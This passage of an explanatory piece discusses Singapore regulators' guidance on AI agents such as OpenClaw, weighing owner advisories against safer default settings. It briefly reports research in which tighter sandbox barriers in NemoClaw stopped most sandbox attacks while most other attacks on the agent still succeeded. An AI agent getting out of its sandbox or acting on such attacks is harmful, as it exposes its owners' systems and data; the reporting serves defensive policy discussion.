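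Supporters of setting conditions on agent use, including IMDA, argue that agents are useful and cannot help without some access. IMDA says accepting the risk should be a deliberate choice, not "the result of default configurations that were overlooked". This approach depends on owners reading the advice and being able to apply it, and neither IMDA nor CSA has reported how many did.

IMDA's remark about overlooked settings is also a good argument for safer default settings, which would protect owners who have never heard of IMDA. The joint guidance asks vendors for systems that fail safely by default. OpenClaw's developers have reasons to resist this change, because a stricter agent fails at ordinary tasks and its owner may then turn the protection off.

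There is some experimental evidence for stricter settings. NemoClaw's tighter barriers stopped most of the sandbox attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried. Most of their other attacks still worked, so the official advice would still be needed even with better defaults. But better defaults would probably help home users more than another advisory, because they take effect without the owner having to do anything.
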